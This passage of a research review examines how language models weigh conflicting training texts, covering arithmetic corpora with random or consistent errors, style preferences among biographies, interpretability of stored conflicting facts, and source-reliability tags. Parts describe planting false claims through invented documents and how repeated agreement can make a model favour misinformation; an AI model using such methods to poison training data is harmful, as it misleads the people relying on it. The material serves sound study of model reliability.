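At 86 million parameters, pair accuracy is 87.4%, 37 points above chance, and the aggregate share is 59.0%, 9 points above its null value. The effect is real, but about a quarter of the size that pair accuracy suggested. The four training runs varied little (a standard deviation of 0.8 points), and the second corpus design gave nearly the same figure. The low shares in the smaller models probably reflect poor arithmetic more than any bias towards error.

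Memorisation doesn't explain the 59%. In the first design the test problems came from the training corpus, so a model could have memorised both solutions to each problem. But it would then have given each solution 50% of the probability.

The evidence from new problems is weaker. Krestnikov trained another set of models on 500,000 texts and tested them on about 2,500 problems not in the training texts. On problems whose correct and incorrect answers have the same length, the 86-million-parameter model had a share of only 45.5%. Models of 418 and 474 million parameters with the newer Qwen3 design reached 56.8% and 54.9%. A 413-million-parameter model with the older GPT-2 design was inconclusive, with 52.3% in one run and 50.1% in the other. Over all the test problems, the share at 474 million parameters was 49.6%, no different from the null. Krestnikov reports that the effect replicated at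 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters, but on new problems it seems to depend on both the architecture and the choice of test items.

Even 59% is far below the probability the corpus would justify. Half the solutions always follow one set of rules, while the other half contain errors that fit no pattern. A careful reader with no prior knowledge of mathematics could work out which half to trust, and would then give the correct answers a probability close to 1.

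A user would often see the right answer anyway, because assistants frequently run at a low "temperature", a setting that makes them choose the most probable continuation nearly every time. *Transcendence* (2024) shows that this works like a majority vote among the experts whose output the model learned from. If the errors scatter, the correct answer is still the most probable one even when its probability is only 0.5. Krestnikov's generation test fits this account. When his 86-million-parameter models always wrote the most probable next character, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of 500 problems, compared with 35.6% for those trained with coherent errors. The gap was already 10 points at 3.5 million parameters, where the aggregate share showed no preference for the truth.

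A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest across many wrong answers is underconfident, because its top answer will be right nearly every time. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same kind of underconfidence in base models that reasoned step by step through grade-school math problems.

### A consistent false rule loses almost nothing

When all the errors followed one false rule, the aggregate share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across the four model sizes, slightly below the 50% null. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to length rather than a mild preference for the false system. The false solutions were shorter by 0.58 characters on average, and an imperfect model loses a little probability with every character it predicts. On problems where the two solutions had the same length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%. In the second corpus design it was 49.3% to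 49.9%, and on new problems it stayed within about two and a half points of 50% at every size up to 474 million parameters.

These models favoured neither correct algebra nor a uniform mistake. The corpus contains two internally consistent systems, each used in half of the texts, and nothing in it favours one over the other. A reader who had seen nothing else could do no better than 50%, so this result shouldn't be counted as a failure to weigh the evidence. The test shows that next-token training gives a model no access to the truth independent of its corpus, but not how a model would behave if the corpus also contained some evidence against the false rule.

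An earlier version of the paper tried to supply such evidence. Its false rule was that a × b equals a × (b − 1), so 10 × 5 gives 40, and up to half of the problems then reported a count of the actual items, which in this example was 50. Krestnikov expected these observations to count against the rule, but pair accuracy, a fair measure here because each problem has only one false answer, stayed at about 49%. He suggests that a model can learn the discrepancy as another rule, since the false answer is always too low by exactly a. He then attached a different excuse to each failed prediction, which should have been hard to learn. Pair accuracy was 48.2%, compared with 49.7% when the excuse was always the same.

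These results are discouraging for the idea that refuted predictions will count against a false theory. However, they come from models with 3.5 million parameters, and the test problems included no observations, so the models would have had to generalize from one kind of text to another. In a related experiment with more favourable results, Krestnikov built checks from another area of mathematics into the coherent-error problems. Pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% at 3.5 million parameters and from 51.4% to 60.5% at 86 million. He did not measure the aggregate share for this condition, so it is unclear how much of the gain is real.

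### False answers that the model can predict

Unlike coherent errors, random errors take many forms and can't be predicted from the problem. A further experiment separates these two differences by using errors that are varied but predictable.

The problems are multiplications. Each false answer is the true product plus an offset from a fixed table of ten, chosen by a digit computed from the problem. For instance, if the digit for 12 × 11 were 3, and 3 meant "add 7", the false answer would be 139 instead of 132. The false answers look about as scattered as random errors, but a model that learns the table can predict them.

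Under these conditions the correct answer lost its advantage. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the aggregate share was about 43% to 45%, against 55% to 57% for random errors in the two smallest. When the offset depended on two or three digits, the models learned the pattern less well and the share returned to about 50%. Krestnikov also tried a scrambled code that gave each problem a fixed false answer, but no model could work out the false answer for a new problem. At 474 million parameters, the share over all problems was 49.1% with this code and 49.6% with ordinary random errors. Apparently, errors that follow a rule lower the share only if the model can learn the rule.

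The models still gave the correct answer more probability than any single false answer. Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the one false answer that the table picks out, and found that the correct answer held 64% to 72% of their combined probability. A model that had learned the table perfectly and matched frequencies would give 50%, and one that had not learned it at all would give about 91%, so these models had learned it in part. The averages suggest that roughly 44% of the total probability went to the correct answer, 24% to the predicted error and 32% to other errors. Krestnikov adds that the random and predictable corpora used different problems, and that the models trained on the predictable one may just have been less confident in the arithmetic.

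### Changing the proportions

If two consistent systems are equally easy to learn, frequency should decide between them, and in the smallest models it largely did.

| Share of texts using the false rule | Pairs in which the false answer was more probable |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

The right-hand column gives the percentage of pairs in which the model found the false answer more probable. It doesn't measure how much probability the model gave either answer, so the 72% in the second row doesn't show that the model overshot the frequency of 0.6. A model that matched frequencies exactly would give the false answer 0.6 on every problem in that row and so would find it more probable in 100% of pairs. The model usually favored the majority system, but with a good deal of variation between problems.

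Krestnikov made a better measurement for random errors by training 86-million-parameter models on corpora in which every problem appears once with its correct solution and one, two or four times with different random errors, then computing the aggregate share for each corpus.

| Random errors per problem | Share expected from frequency matching | Measured aggregate share | Same, equal-length answers only |
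|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

The correct answer's share of the probability falls as the number of errors per problem rises, but more slowly than its frequency does. The odds the models gave the correct answer were about 1.3 times the odds implied by its frequency with one error per problem, 1.6 times with two and 2.3 times with four. On answers of equal length, the factors are 1.3, 1.4 and 1.8. The models favour the correct answer because it is regular, and this preference does not shrink when errors outnumber correct answers. But it is too small to overcome a majority of errors. With four errors to every correct solution, nearly two thirds of the probability went to wrong answers. There were only two training runs per row, so the exact factors deserve little weight.

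An earlier version also reported that the correct answer won 67% of pairs when only a tenth of the texts were correct, and presented this as a preference for truth that persists even when incorrect texts outnumber correct ones nine to one. The latest version reports 59.9% and no longer treats the result as evidence of a preference. If 90% of the probability were spread evenly over 18 errors, each would get 0.05, which is less than the 0.10 left for the correct answer.

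### The compression hypothesis

Krestnikov's original explanation starts from the link between prediction and compression. A program that gives the next token a probability q can store that token in −log₂ q bits, so lowering the training loss amounts to shortening the compressed corpus. The shortest encoding writes down any general rules once, then records whatever those rules fail to predict. Random errors therefore take many bits to store, whereas a single false rule takes about as many as the true one. On this view, training favours whichever set of answers is easier to compress, and it favours true answers only because errors are usually irregular.

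In intermediate cases, each wrong answer follows one of several false rules, chosen at random. The rules are short, but the encoding must also record which one was used for each problem. This takes one bit per problem with two rules, or 5,000 bits for 5,000 problems, and 3.3 bits per problem with ten. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the correct answer's advantage returns with the second rule and grows as more rules are added.

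The aggregate share of the 3.5-million-parameter models does not show this, although pair accuracy for the same models seemed to confirm it strongly. The first version presented the pair-accuracy result as one of the main findings.

| False rules in circulation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | 46.6% | 77.6% | 82.8% | 84.8% | 88.3% |
| Aggregate share | 47.9% | 47.8% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 38.7% |

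The rise from 47% to 78% comes from splitting the incorrect half of the data between two false rules. With one false rule, the correct and incorrect answers each have a share of 0.5. With two, the correct answer still has 0.5 but each incorrect answer has only 0.25, so the correct answer is favored. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that competing false rules restore a preference for the truth.

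A second test varied how much information it takes to describe the false system, in four steps labelled 1, 4, 16 and 64, while leaving the choice of error unpredictable. If compressibility matters by degrees, the correct answer's share of the probability should rise from step to step. At 86 million parameters it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, and in the smallest models it fell steeply. The first step has a single false rule, yet the correct answer held 55.6% to 63.0% of the probability at every model size. Krestnikov records this as the one consistent corruption that did lose ground, so a false system can be penalised even when it is consistent. The effect was smaller in the larger models, which would make sense if this rule was harder to learn than the correct one, but he has not shown that.

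He also measured compressibility with gzip, a standard file-compression program. Across nine conditions, pair accuracy tended to be higher when the compression gap between correct and incorrect solutions was larger (a rank correlation of 0.67). Four of the nine were the conditions with several false rules, where splitting inflates pair accuracy. Over the five rule counts in the table, the gap's correlation with the aggregate share is −0.90, but five points are too few to establish even the sign. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) notes that researchers do not agree on how to assess compression, so a different measure might give different results.

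There is a theoretical reason to doubt the graded version of the hypothesis. Matching the corpus frequencies minimises the training loss however many bits the false half of the answers takes to encode. Using ten false rules instead of one makes each false answer harder to predict, but it doesn't lower the total probability that false answers should receive. The truth can have an advantage only because real models fall short of the optimum, and how they fall short depends on the training process and can't be determined from description lengths.

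The remaining finding is that errors a model cannot predict lose some probability to the correct answer, at least in the larger models, while errors it can predict generally lose none. Krestnikov now offers compression as one interpretation of this difference and says his experiments do not measure compression.

### Wikipedia paragraphs with altered names

Krestnikov tested whether the contrast extends to ordinary prose by making false versions of 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing the names, dates and numbers in them. The random version replaces each one with an arbitrary item of the same kind, so a Japanese city may appear in a passage on French history. The coherent version uses a single mapping throughout, so France always becomes Japan, Paris always becomes Tokyo, and the altered paragraphs agree with one another.

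Models trained on equal numbers of true and altered paragraphs assigned the true paragraph a higher probability in 70% to 71% of pairs when the replacements were random, and in 46% to 49% when they were coherent. Earlier versions of the paper counted this as a replication. But 71% is not evidence of a preference for true paragraphs, because random replacement can produce very many false paragraphs, and a model that matched the frequencies in its training data would assign the true one a higher probability in nearly every pair.

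The aggregate share was no help either, because it could not have detected a preference for the true name. Krestnikov computed it for paragraphs with only one name to replace, which had 2,764 possible false versions on average. Models trained on unaltered Wikipedia should have scored about 100% but scored between 1.7% and 5.6%, because the tiny probabilities of thousands of false names added up to more than the probability of the true one. Models trained with random replacements scored between 1.6% and 4.0%.

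The result for coherent replacements is easier to accept, since each paragraph has only one false version. The models showed little preference between text about France and the same text with France renamed Japan. The share averaged 52.4% on the single-name paragraphs, which is consistent with this result, although only 25 of those paragraphs had true and false names of equal length. The results on ordinary prose therefore give some support to the finding about consistent errors, but none so far to the finding about scattered errors.

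### From arithmetic to disputed claims

All of this comes from a single-author preprint whose main conclusions changed between versions. To his credit, the author reported the faults he found in his own measure and released the code and the results of individual runs. The models are small, and all were trained for the same number of steps regardless of size. Nearly all the usable results concern formal mathematics, where truth follows rules that a model can learn. Disputed claims about drugs or historical events usually have no such rules, so the advantage from regularity may be absent.

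With these reservations, the experiments suggest that the probability a model gives a falsehood depends on whether the incorrect sources agree with one another. If a hundred biographies give a hundred different wrong birth years for a person, no single wrong year will get much probability, and the correct year may get somewhat more than its share of the texts. If they all give the same wrong year, its probability will match its share of the texts, and it will usually be the more probable answer once it outnumbers the correct year.

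This partly resembles a sensible use of evidence. Sources that err independently tend to err in different directions, so agreement is normally a sign of truth. But copying also produces agreement, which is why a careful reader would discount the eighty unanimous posts in the earlier example. Nothing in Krestnikov's results suggests that a model would do the same, and the finding on consistent errors suggests that a model is more likely to favor a false claim when the sources making it all agree.

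Many disputed questions also have only two possible answers, such as whether a food additive is safe, so everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. Their reasons may contradict each other, and a model that tracks reasons could conceivably give their answer less probability as a result. For questions like these, the half-and-half experiments give little reason to expect a model to assign the true answer a probability higher than the share of texts that give it.

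## Conflicting biographies in different styles

Krestnikov's solutions all have the same format, so his models could distinguish conflicting solutions only by their mathematics. Ordinary documents offer other clues, such as whether the text reads like a newspaper report or a novel, and whether it contains misspellings. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran what seems to be the first controlled test of whether such features affect which of two conflicting claims a model favours. They included each claim in the same number of texts, so a model that relied only on frequency would favour neither.

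### Two life stories for each person

The researchers invented 1,000 people and gave each one two sets of details, which conflicted on birth date, birth place, university, major and employer. To compare newspapers with novels, for instance, they produced five biographies in newspaper style from one set and five in novel style from the other. In their examples, Olivia Hamilton is born in Nanjing in 2012 in the newspaper version and in Paris in 1803 in the novel version, which opens with "Once upon a time". Each style had fifty templates, so no result depends on a single wording.

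They used these biographies to fine-tune LLaMA-2-7B, a base model from Meta with seven billion parameters. The fine-tuning was more next-token training, with five passes through the biographies. The people are invented, so the model had no earlier information about them, and neither version of their lives is true.

After training, Li and colleagues took short, plain statements such as "Olivia Hamilton's birthday is", completed them once with each version's detail, and compared the two probabilities. The preference score for style A over style B is the share of pairs in which A's statement is the more probable:

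Pr(A, B) = (number of pairs with P(statement from A) > P(statement from B)) / (number of pairs).

A model with no preference scores about 50%. The score resembles Krestnikov's pair accuracy, but splitting probability among many errors doesn't inflate it, because each side has only one answer.

Like pair accuracy, the score depends only on which version gets the higher probability, so a model that gave the newspaper version 0.51 and the novel version 0.49 for every person would score 100%. It also cannot show whether the model is calibrated to the truth, since there is no true birthday to compare with the probabilities.

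### Formal styles win more often

| Comparison (score is for the first) | Birth date | Birth place | University | Major | Employer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper, novel | 80.1% | 58.2% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 63.9% |
| Newspaper, social media | 77.6% | 58.5% | 61.3% | 53.7% | 52.5% | 60.7% |
| Scientific report, novel | 75.5% | 53.4% | 57.2% | 62.6% | 60.2% | 61.8% |
| Scientific report, social media | 76.0% | 55.5% | 54.3% | 55.8% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
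| Newspaper, scientific report | 48.3% | 49.1% | 55.5% | 48.5% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| Social media, novel | 52.9% | 51.4% | 46.2% | 54.7% | 45.8% | 50.2% |
| Correct spelling, poor spelling | 74.5% | 66.3% | 54.4% | 48.1% | 54.0% | 59.5% |

The model favoured both formal styles over both informal ones and showed no overall preference within either group. It also favoured biographies with correct spelling. If the researchers tested all 1,000 people on each attribute, sampling error would be about 1.6 percentage points for a single entry and less for an average, which is too small to explain the averages near 60%. The table does not show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

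Birth dates account for a good part of the effect. Without them, the average for newspapers over novels drops from 63.9% to 59.9%, and for newspapers over social media from 60.7% to 56.5%. One possible reason is that a model has weak priors about dates, whereas it may assign a higher probability to a famous university than to an obscure one, whatever the style of the biography. Such priors would add noise and pull the score towards 50%.

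Li and colleagues also compared ten styles at once, with different details in each. The most probable answer came from textbooks, newspapers, scientific reports and Wikipedia articles more often than from the less formal styles.

These results could mean that the model treats formal texts as more credible, or just that it learns more easily from them. When the researchers trained separate models on one style each, with no conflicts, the models trained on newspapers and scientific reports learned the facts faster and answered more multiple-choice questions correctly at the end. Models also learned faster from correctly spelled texts. If a model remembers one version better after five passes, it will tend to favor that version even without judging the source.

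Later work supports the general point that style affects how much a model learns. *FictionalQA* (2025) trained models on invented documents and found that their style affected how well the models answered multiple-choice questions about the facts in them. *Register Always Matters* (2025) trained models on up to 100 billion tokens from a single register (a kind of text, such as instructions or informational writing) and found striking differences in benchmark accuracy between registers. However, neither experiment used conflicting sources, and the texts in the second differed in content as well as style.

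### Matching the style of the question

The style of the test statements could also raise the newspaper version's probability by itself, without the model treating newspapers as more reliable. In the sum over kinds of source, newspapers get more weight when the context reads like a newspaper, and the plain test statements are arguably closer to a news report than to a novel.

Li and colleagues rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel, so that people were born "under the bright sky of" a city. If the match between question and source had been the main cause, these statements should have favoured the novels. But the average preference for newspapers over novels barely moved, from 63.9% to 64.8%, and the preference over social media rose from 60.7% to 63.1%.

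Li and colleagues conclude that the style of the test statement has no significant effect. This holds for the averages but not for individual attributes. In the comparison of newspapers with novels, the score for birth dates fell from 80.1% to 57.0% while the score for majors rose from 63.7% to 83.5%, and these changes offset each other in the average. The direction of the preference looks robust, but its size for any particular kind of fact depends heavily on the wording of the test statement. Prior expectations about dates do not explain this dependence.

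### Larger models and other languages

The preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size in Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes. It reached 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters, compared with 60.7% for LLaMA-2-7B. Li and colleagues take this growth as a sign that only larger models pick up such abstract features. The growth may also reflect how well each model learned the biographies, since a small model that had learned little from them would score near 50% whatever its preferences.

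Two Chinese models, trained on translated biographies, gave similar results to LLaMA-2-7B. Baichuan-7B scored 60.1% and deepseek-llm-7B scored 57.2% for preferring newspapers to social media, and both scored 58.8% for preferring correct spelling. Pythia-6.9B had by far the strongest preference for newspapers but the weakest for correct spelling, at 53.3%. If both preferences came from a single estimate of how careful a writer is, they should rise together. The researchers suggest that differences in the models' original training data or training methods may explain the variation.

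### The consistency hypothesis

Next-token training never marks a statement as true or false, so it is not obvious why a model would favour newspapers. Gao and colleagues describe ordinary training as processing all content as equivalent samples. *The SMeL Test* (2025) adds that models see documents without information about their origin, and so have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. Style could let a model recognise a newspaper, but it does not explain why the model would prefer one.

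To explain the preference, Li and colleagues propose a "consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis", in which a model learns which features go with agreement between texts and then favours new information that has those features. Facts stated in newspapers and scientific reports tend to appear in other documents too, while those stated in novels often don't.

They tested the hypothesis with features that had no earlier associations. In the first version, each attributed biography began with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from group A or group B. The experiment then went as follows:

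1. The researchers divided the invented people into an evidence set and a test set.
2. For each person in the evidence set, a newspaper from group A gave one version of the details and a newspaper from group B gave a conflicting one.
3. They added further biographies of the same person that named no source, of which m repeated A's version and n repeated B's. The ratio m:n ranged from 5:5 to 9:1.
4. For each person in the test set, they included only one biography from A and one from B, with no supporting texts.
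5. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on everything together and computed the preference score on the test people.

Each test person has one text from A and one from B, so a model can favour A's version only by generalising from what it learned about A and B in the evidence set.

When the support was equal, the preference score was close to 50%. As the ratio shifted towards A, the score for A rose on all five attributes. At a ratio of 9:1, the preference grew gradually and levelled off at about the tenth pass through the training data.

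A second version replaced the newspaper names with volume numbers of a single publication, "Global News". Volumes below 1,000 belonged to group A and volumes above 1,000 to group B. The model again came to favour the better-supported group, which required it to distinguish numbers above 1,000 from those below, not just memorise a few names.

### Erasing and reversing the preference for newspapers

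The experiment with invented sources shows that a model can acquire a preference in this way, but not that its preference for newspapers arose this way in the original training. Li and colleagues therefore tried to undo that preference by repeating the experiment with newspaper and novel styles instead, and varying how often the other texts agreed with each style.

Without supporting texts, the model favoured newspapers as before. When equal numbers of texts supported newspapers and novels, the preference disappeared, with a score near 50%. When texts supporting the novels' version outnumbered those supporting the newspapers' by nine to one, the model favoured the novels' facts even about people who had no supporting texts.

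This is fairly good evidence that agreement with other texts can control a preference for a style. It is weaker evidence about where the preference came from, since something that can remove a preference need not be what produced it. The researchers acknowledge that they ran no such experiment on pretraining because of the cost. It is also unclear how widely the change applies, since the model may have learned that novels are right about invented people in short biographies but still favour newspapers on everything else.

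### Agreement is not reliability

These experiments contradict simple frequency matching at the level of single claims. The two versions of a test person's life appear equally often, but the model consistently favours one. It applies what it has learned about the sources to new claims, as a reader weighing evidence would have to do.

However, we would expect this result if the model were matching frequencies at a higher level. At a ratio of 9:1, a biography that names no source repeats A's version nine times out of ten. The test statements name no source either, so a model that had learned this pattern would predict that they also agree with A when they describe a new person. To do this, it would have to store new facts together with their source, or absorb more from A's texts, which would be a case of implicit meta-learning. It would not need a notion of truth in either case.

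The position of the source's name also affected the model's internal representations. When the newspaper's name came before the biography, the representations of texts from the same group moved closer together, but when the name came at the end, they did not separate by group. A language model processes text from left to right, so a name at the end cannot affect how it processes the facts before it. The comparison covers only four newspaper names and concerns representations rather than preference scores.

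Whether the learned preference helps on disputed claims depends on whether the majority is right. Suppose the majority of texts is right on 95 of 100 questions. A source that is always right agrees with the majority on 95 questions, while a source that always repeats the majority agrees on all 100. The second source scores slightly higher on agreement, but it is wrong on the five questions where the first would be most useful.

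Agreement is also easy to produce. The supporting texts in the experiment were reworded copies, made by inserting the same details into different templates, but they still raised the model's preference for the source they agreed with. That preference carried over to claims no other text supported. If many forums repeat the claims of one conspiracy site, the same process could make a model favour the site on other topics too.

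The size of the preference is also hard to judge. Anyone who knows that novels are fiction would give a newspaper's version a probability well above 0.5 when the only competing account begins with "Once upon a time". A score of 64% shows that the model favors the newspaper's version, but not whether it favors it strongly enough.

Style seems to matter less when a model compares texts in its prompt. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan et al., 2024) found that models mostly ignore features such as scientific references and a neutral tone when they answer from web pages provided this way. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) did find a preference for government and newspaper sources in prompts, but repeating the less credible source could reverse it.

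### Where a model holds two conflicting facts

A preference score shows which of two conflicting facts a model favours, but not what happens inside the model. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine its choice between two facts learned from contradictory texts. Researchers call a conflict between learned facts an intra-memory conflict, to distinguish it from a conflict between what a model has learned and what its prompt contains. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) predicts intra-memory conflicts for facts that change over time and facts that people dispute.

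Pham and colleagues wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people. For 1,000 of them, they added a second biography with a different university or employer. The names of the universities and employers are random letters, so one biography has Niels Cavalli study at the "University of Ukopnwm" and the other at the "University of Ohfgrgr". Both use the same wording up to that point, so style gives no hint. The researchers trained GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, for 40 passes over these texts, and the newer Qwen3-4B for 20. They then gave each model the shared opening and compared the probabilities of the two continuations.

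Each continuation follows the opening once, so frequency matching would make them equally probable. In GPT-2 XL they nearly were on average, with the first fact's probability exceeding the second's by only 0.017. For individual people, however, the model noticeably favoured one fact or the other, with no difference in frequency or style to justify it. The average absolute gap between the two probabilities was 0.27, and about 0.36 with two other wordings of the prompt. If the two continuations shared all the probability, a gap of 0.27 would mean about 0.64 against 0.36. A preference score would miss these gaps because it averages over many people.

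Pham and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to find where in the model the facts compete. A transformer passes an internal vector through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention component adds information from earlier words, and then a second component, the MLP, processes the result. The logit lens converts the vector after each of these steps into next-token probabilities, as if the model stopped there. Comparing these probabilities shows which steps make each competing fact more likely. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the largest contributions came from layer 21 onwards, and attention contributed more than the MLPs.

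This shows only where the probabilities change. The researchers used activation patching to test whether these components affect the outcome. They recorded an attention component's output while the model completed a biography without a conflict, then inserted it at the same place while the model completed a conflicting one. Inserting an output recorded from the biography of someone who had attended the University of Ukopnwm should have made that university more likely.

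Patching had a modest effect in GPT-2 XL, strongest at layers 43 and 44. Patching layer 44 towards the first fact increased that fact's average lead from 0.017 to 0.073, and patching towards the second turned the lead into a deficit of 0.038. An earlier version of the paper also reports that patching typically made the inserted fact the model's top choice, when it had not been before, in 10% to 20% of cases for universities and 5% to 15% for employers.

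A recording from another person's biography includes irrelevant information about that person. Pham and colleagues therefore trained a second copy of the model on one consistent biography per person and took the recordings for the same person from this copy. With these recordings, the highest success rate in GPT-2 XL was 27%, at layer 44. In Qwen3-4B, ordinary patching already succeeded in up to 70% of cases. The researchers suspect that larger and more modern models are better at extracting the relevant information from a noisy recording, but say this needs testing on more models.

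The latest version adds two models, Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-2.7B, and real conflicts from the DynamicQA question set. It also examines individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention component. Success rose steeply until the researchers had intervened on about 2% of the heads in Qwen3-4B (about 23 heads) and OPT-2.7B, or 5% in GPT-2 XL (about 60 heads) and Llama-3.2-1B, and then levelled off. Most of the influential heads were in the final layers, although Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-2.7B also had some in the first layer, where the logit lens is less reliable.

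Intervention can therefore change which fact the model states, but this does not show that the late layers compare the two facts. The inserted recording was taken just before the model wrote the desired answer, so it probably already contains that answer. The researchers may only have found where the model reads out its choice. Individual heads may also support both facts rather than just one. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that when memory and prompt conflict, highly influential heads support both at once.

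Pham and colleagues used one text for each side of every conflict and did not study why the model prefers one fact to the other. Repeating their measurements on biographies like those in *Formality is Favored*, where one side has the more formal style or the better-supported source, could help explain why. If the favoured fact were already ahead in the early layers, the preference would probably come from how strongly the model had stored it. If it overtook the other fact only in the late layers, that would suggest that the model takes the source into account when it answers.

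## Sources marked reliable or unreliable, and planted false documents

Li and colleagues had two sources contradict each other about every person, so their model always had two versions to choose between. A source's track record might also matter when nothing contradicts it, because a model could learn more from texts that resemble those that were useful to it before. Two experiments seem to give conflicting results. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) found such an effect when random strings marked the sources. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used tens of thousands of invented documents to plant false claims in a model, and the model adopted the claims to about the same degree whether the documents cited famous institutions, fictional ones or none.

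### Two tags with opposite records

Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Pythia-2.8B on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with aliases, which are short random strings, so the model had to learn from the training texts whom each alias stood for. Some of these texts are definitions, each containing a tag, an alias and a name. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" uses the tag "qwerty" and defines xyz as Cleopatra. The tags, which stand in for sources, are also random strings. They have no meaning before fine-tuning, so any systematic difference in how the model treats them must come from this training.

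The experiment has two stages and a test:

1. In the first stage, 1,000 people have a definition under a reliable tag and another 1,000 have one under an unreliable tag. The model also sees five questions and answers about each alias, on matters such as occupation and nationality. Under the reliable tag, the answers fit the named person, so xyz is a queen. Under the unreliable tag they never do. A definition might make abc Socrates, for example, while the answers have abc living in the United Kingdom.
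2. In the second stage, the model sees only definitions of new aliases, 320 for each tag, with no questions about them.
3. The researchers then ask six questions about each new alias and count the answers that match the named person.

Definitions and questions appear in separate documents, so the model has to connect them. The second stage does not reward the model for treating the two tags differently.

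The model answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant". They plot the results over 20 training runs, each with fresh tags and aliases, but give no single figure for the gap. The gap widened when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, a kind of question absent from the training texts. The training loss on the definitions was almost identical for the two tags, so the model had apparently learned both sets equally well but made more use of the set tagged reliable when answering questions.

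They call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it usually requires an algorithm designed for the purpose. Here, ordinary next-token training was enough to make the model learn more from texts with a marker that had previously appeared on useful texts.

The gap is small, and the evidence justified a much larger one. Someone who had seen one source be right about a thousand people and another be wrong about a thousand would accept nearly every new definition from the first and reject nearly every one from the second. The model also absorbed the unreliable definitions to some extent in the first stage, and they slightly lowered its accuracy compared with having no definitions.

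"Reliable" here means that a source agrees with other training texts, as in Li and colleagues' consistency hypothesis. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and misunderstandings could mislead a model because so much text seems to support them.

### When the tag outweighs the evidence

In the main experiment, the tag perfectly predicted whether a definition would fit the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then weakened this correlation by varying α, the share of the reliable tag's definitions that fit the answers, and making the same share of the unreliable tag's definitions not fit. At α = 0.5, the tag carries no information, and the model absorbed definitions according to whether they fit, regardless of tag. As α rose, the difference in how strongly the model absorbed the two tags' definitions grew.

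At α = 0.95, the model learned definitions that had the reliable tag but contradicted the answers more strongly than definitions that had the unreliable tag and agreed with them. A careful reader would do the reverse. A tag that is right 95% of the time gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of a new definition, but five answers that are false of the named person should overturn those odds. However, this result comes from asking for the name behind the alias, and only the definition gives a name, so the model had no better-supported name to offer.

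The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models with one billion parameters and grew with model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, since the effect requires factual knowledge, for instance that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom. They also found the effect in larger GPT-Neo models, in LLaMA-2-7B and with questions about films and books. The evidence from T5-3B, which has a different architecture, is less convincing. Its accuracy fell during single-stage training, and the two-stage test on films and books seems to show no effect.

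Models can show this gap without prior knowledge of the world. A 70-million-parameter model trained from scratch on a puzzle in which aliases stand for numbers showed a weak but statistically clear gap over 50 runs. So did an image classifier trained on grids of handwritten digits.

In the second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also defined 320 people under a tag the model had never seen. When they asked for the names behind the aliases, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one, which does not fit their other results. They say they are unsure how to explain it. When they trained on the texts from both stages together, the model did better with the reliable tag.

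### Gradient alignment and selective retrieval

The first proposed mechanism concerns how learning one text changes the model's predictions about another. A gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest, and a training step moves a short distance the opposite way. For plain gradient descent, a step of size η on a definition d changes the loss on a question q by approximately

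change in L(q) ≈ −η ∇L(q) · ∇L(d).

When the gradients for a definition and its question point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer. According to the gradient-alignment hypothesis, the first stage of training makes the gradients of definitions under the reliable tag align better with those of their questions.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this after the first stage, on definitions and questions that the model had not yet seen. The gradients' dot product and cosine similarity, which ignores their lengths, were both higher for the reliable tag. The squared distance between the gradients either did not differ between the tags or was larger for the reliable tag, which the researchers attributed to longer gradients under that tag.

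The formula makes this finding less surprising, because if a model learns more about a question from one definition than from another, the gradients will usually be better aligned, whatever the reason. The open question is why the first stage produces the alignment. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that it comes from a known side effect of training on small random batches, which is to favour parameter settings where the gradients of different batches are aligned. This effect weakens as batches grow. The gap between the tags also shrank with larger batches, and it effectively vanished when each step used almost the whole dataset. But accuracy fell on everything else at the same time, so the test is not conclusive.

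In the second hypothesis, selective retrieval, the effect arises when the model answers questions. During the first stage, the model might store definitions with the two tags slightly differently and learn to retrieve only the useful kind. It would then store new definitions in the same way as earlier ones with the same tag, and continue to retrieve only those with the tag that had marked useful definitions.

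If retrieval depended on recalling the tag, the tag used to define an alias should be detectable in the model's internal state. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for it with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on that state. The probes could identify the tag when the alias came first and the tag second, but not in the usual order of tag, alias and name. The gap between the tags appeared in both orders, so recalling the tag probably doesn't produce it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find it plausible, but cannot confirm, that the model still reads only from wherever reliable definitions are stored, without representing the tag itself.

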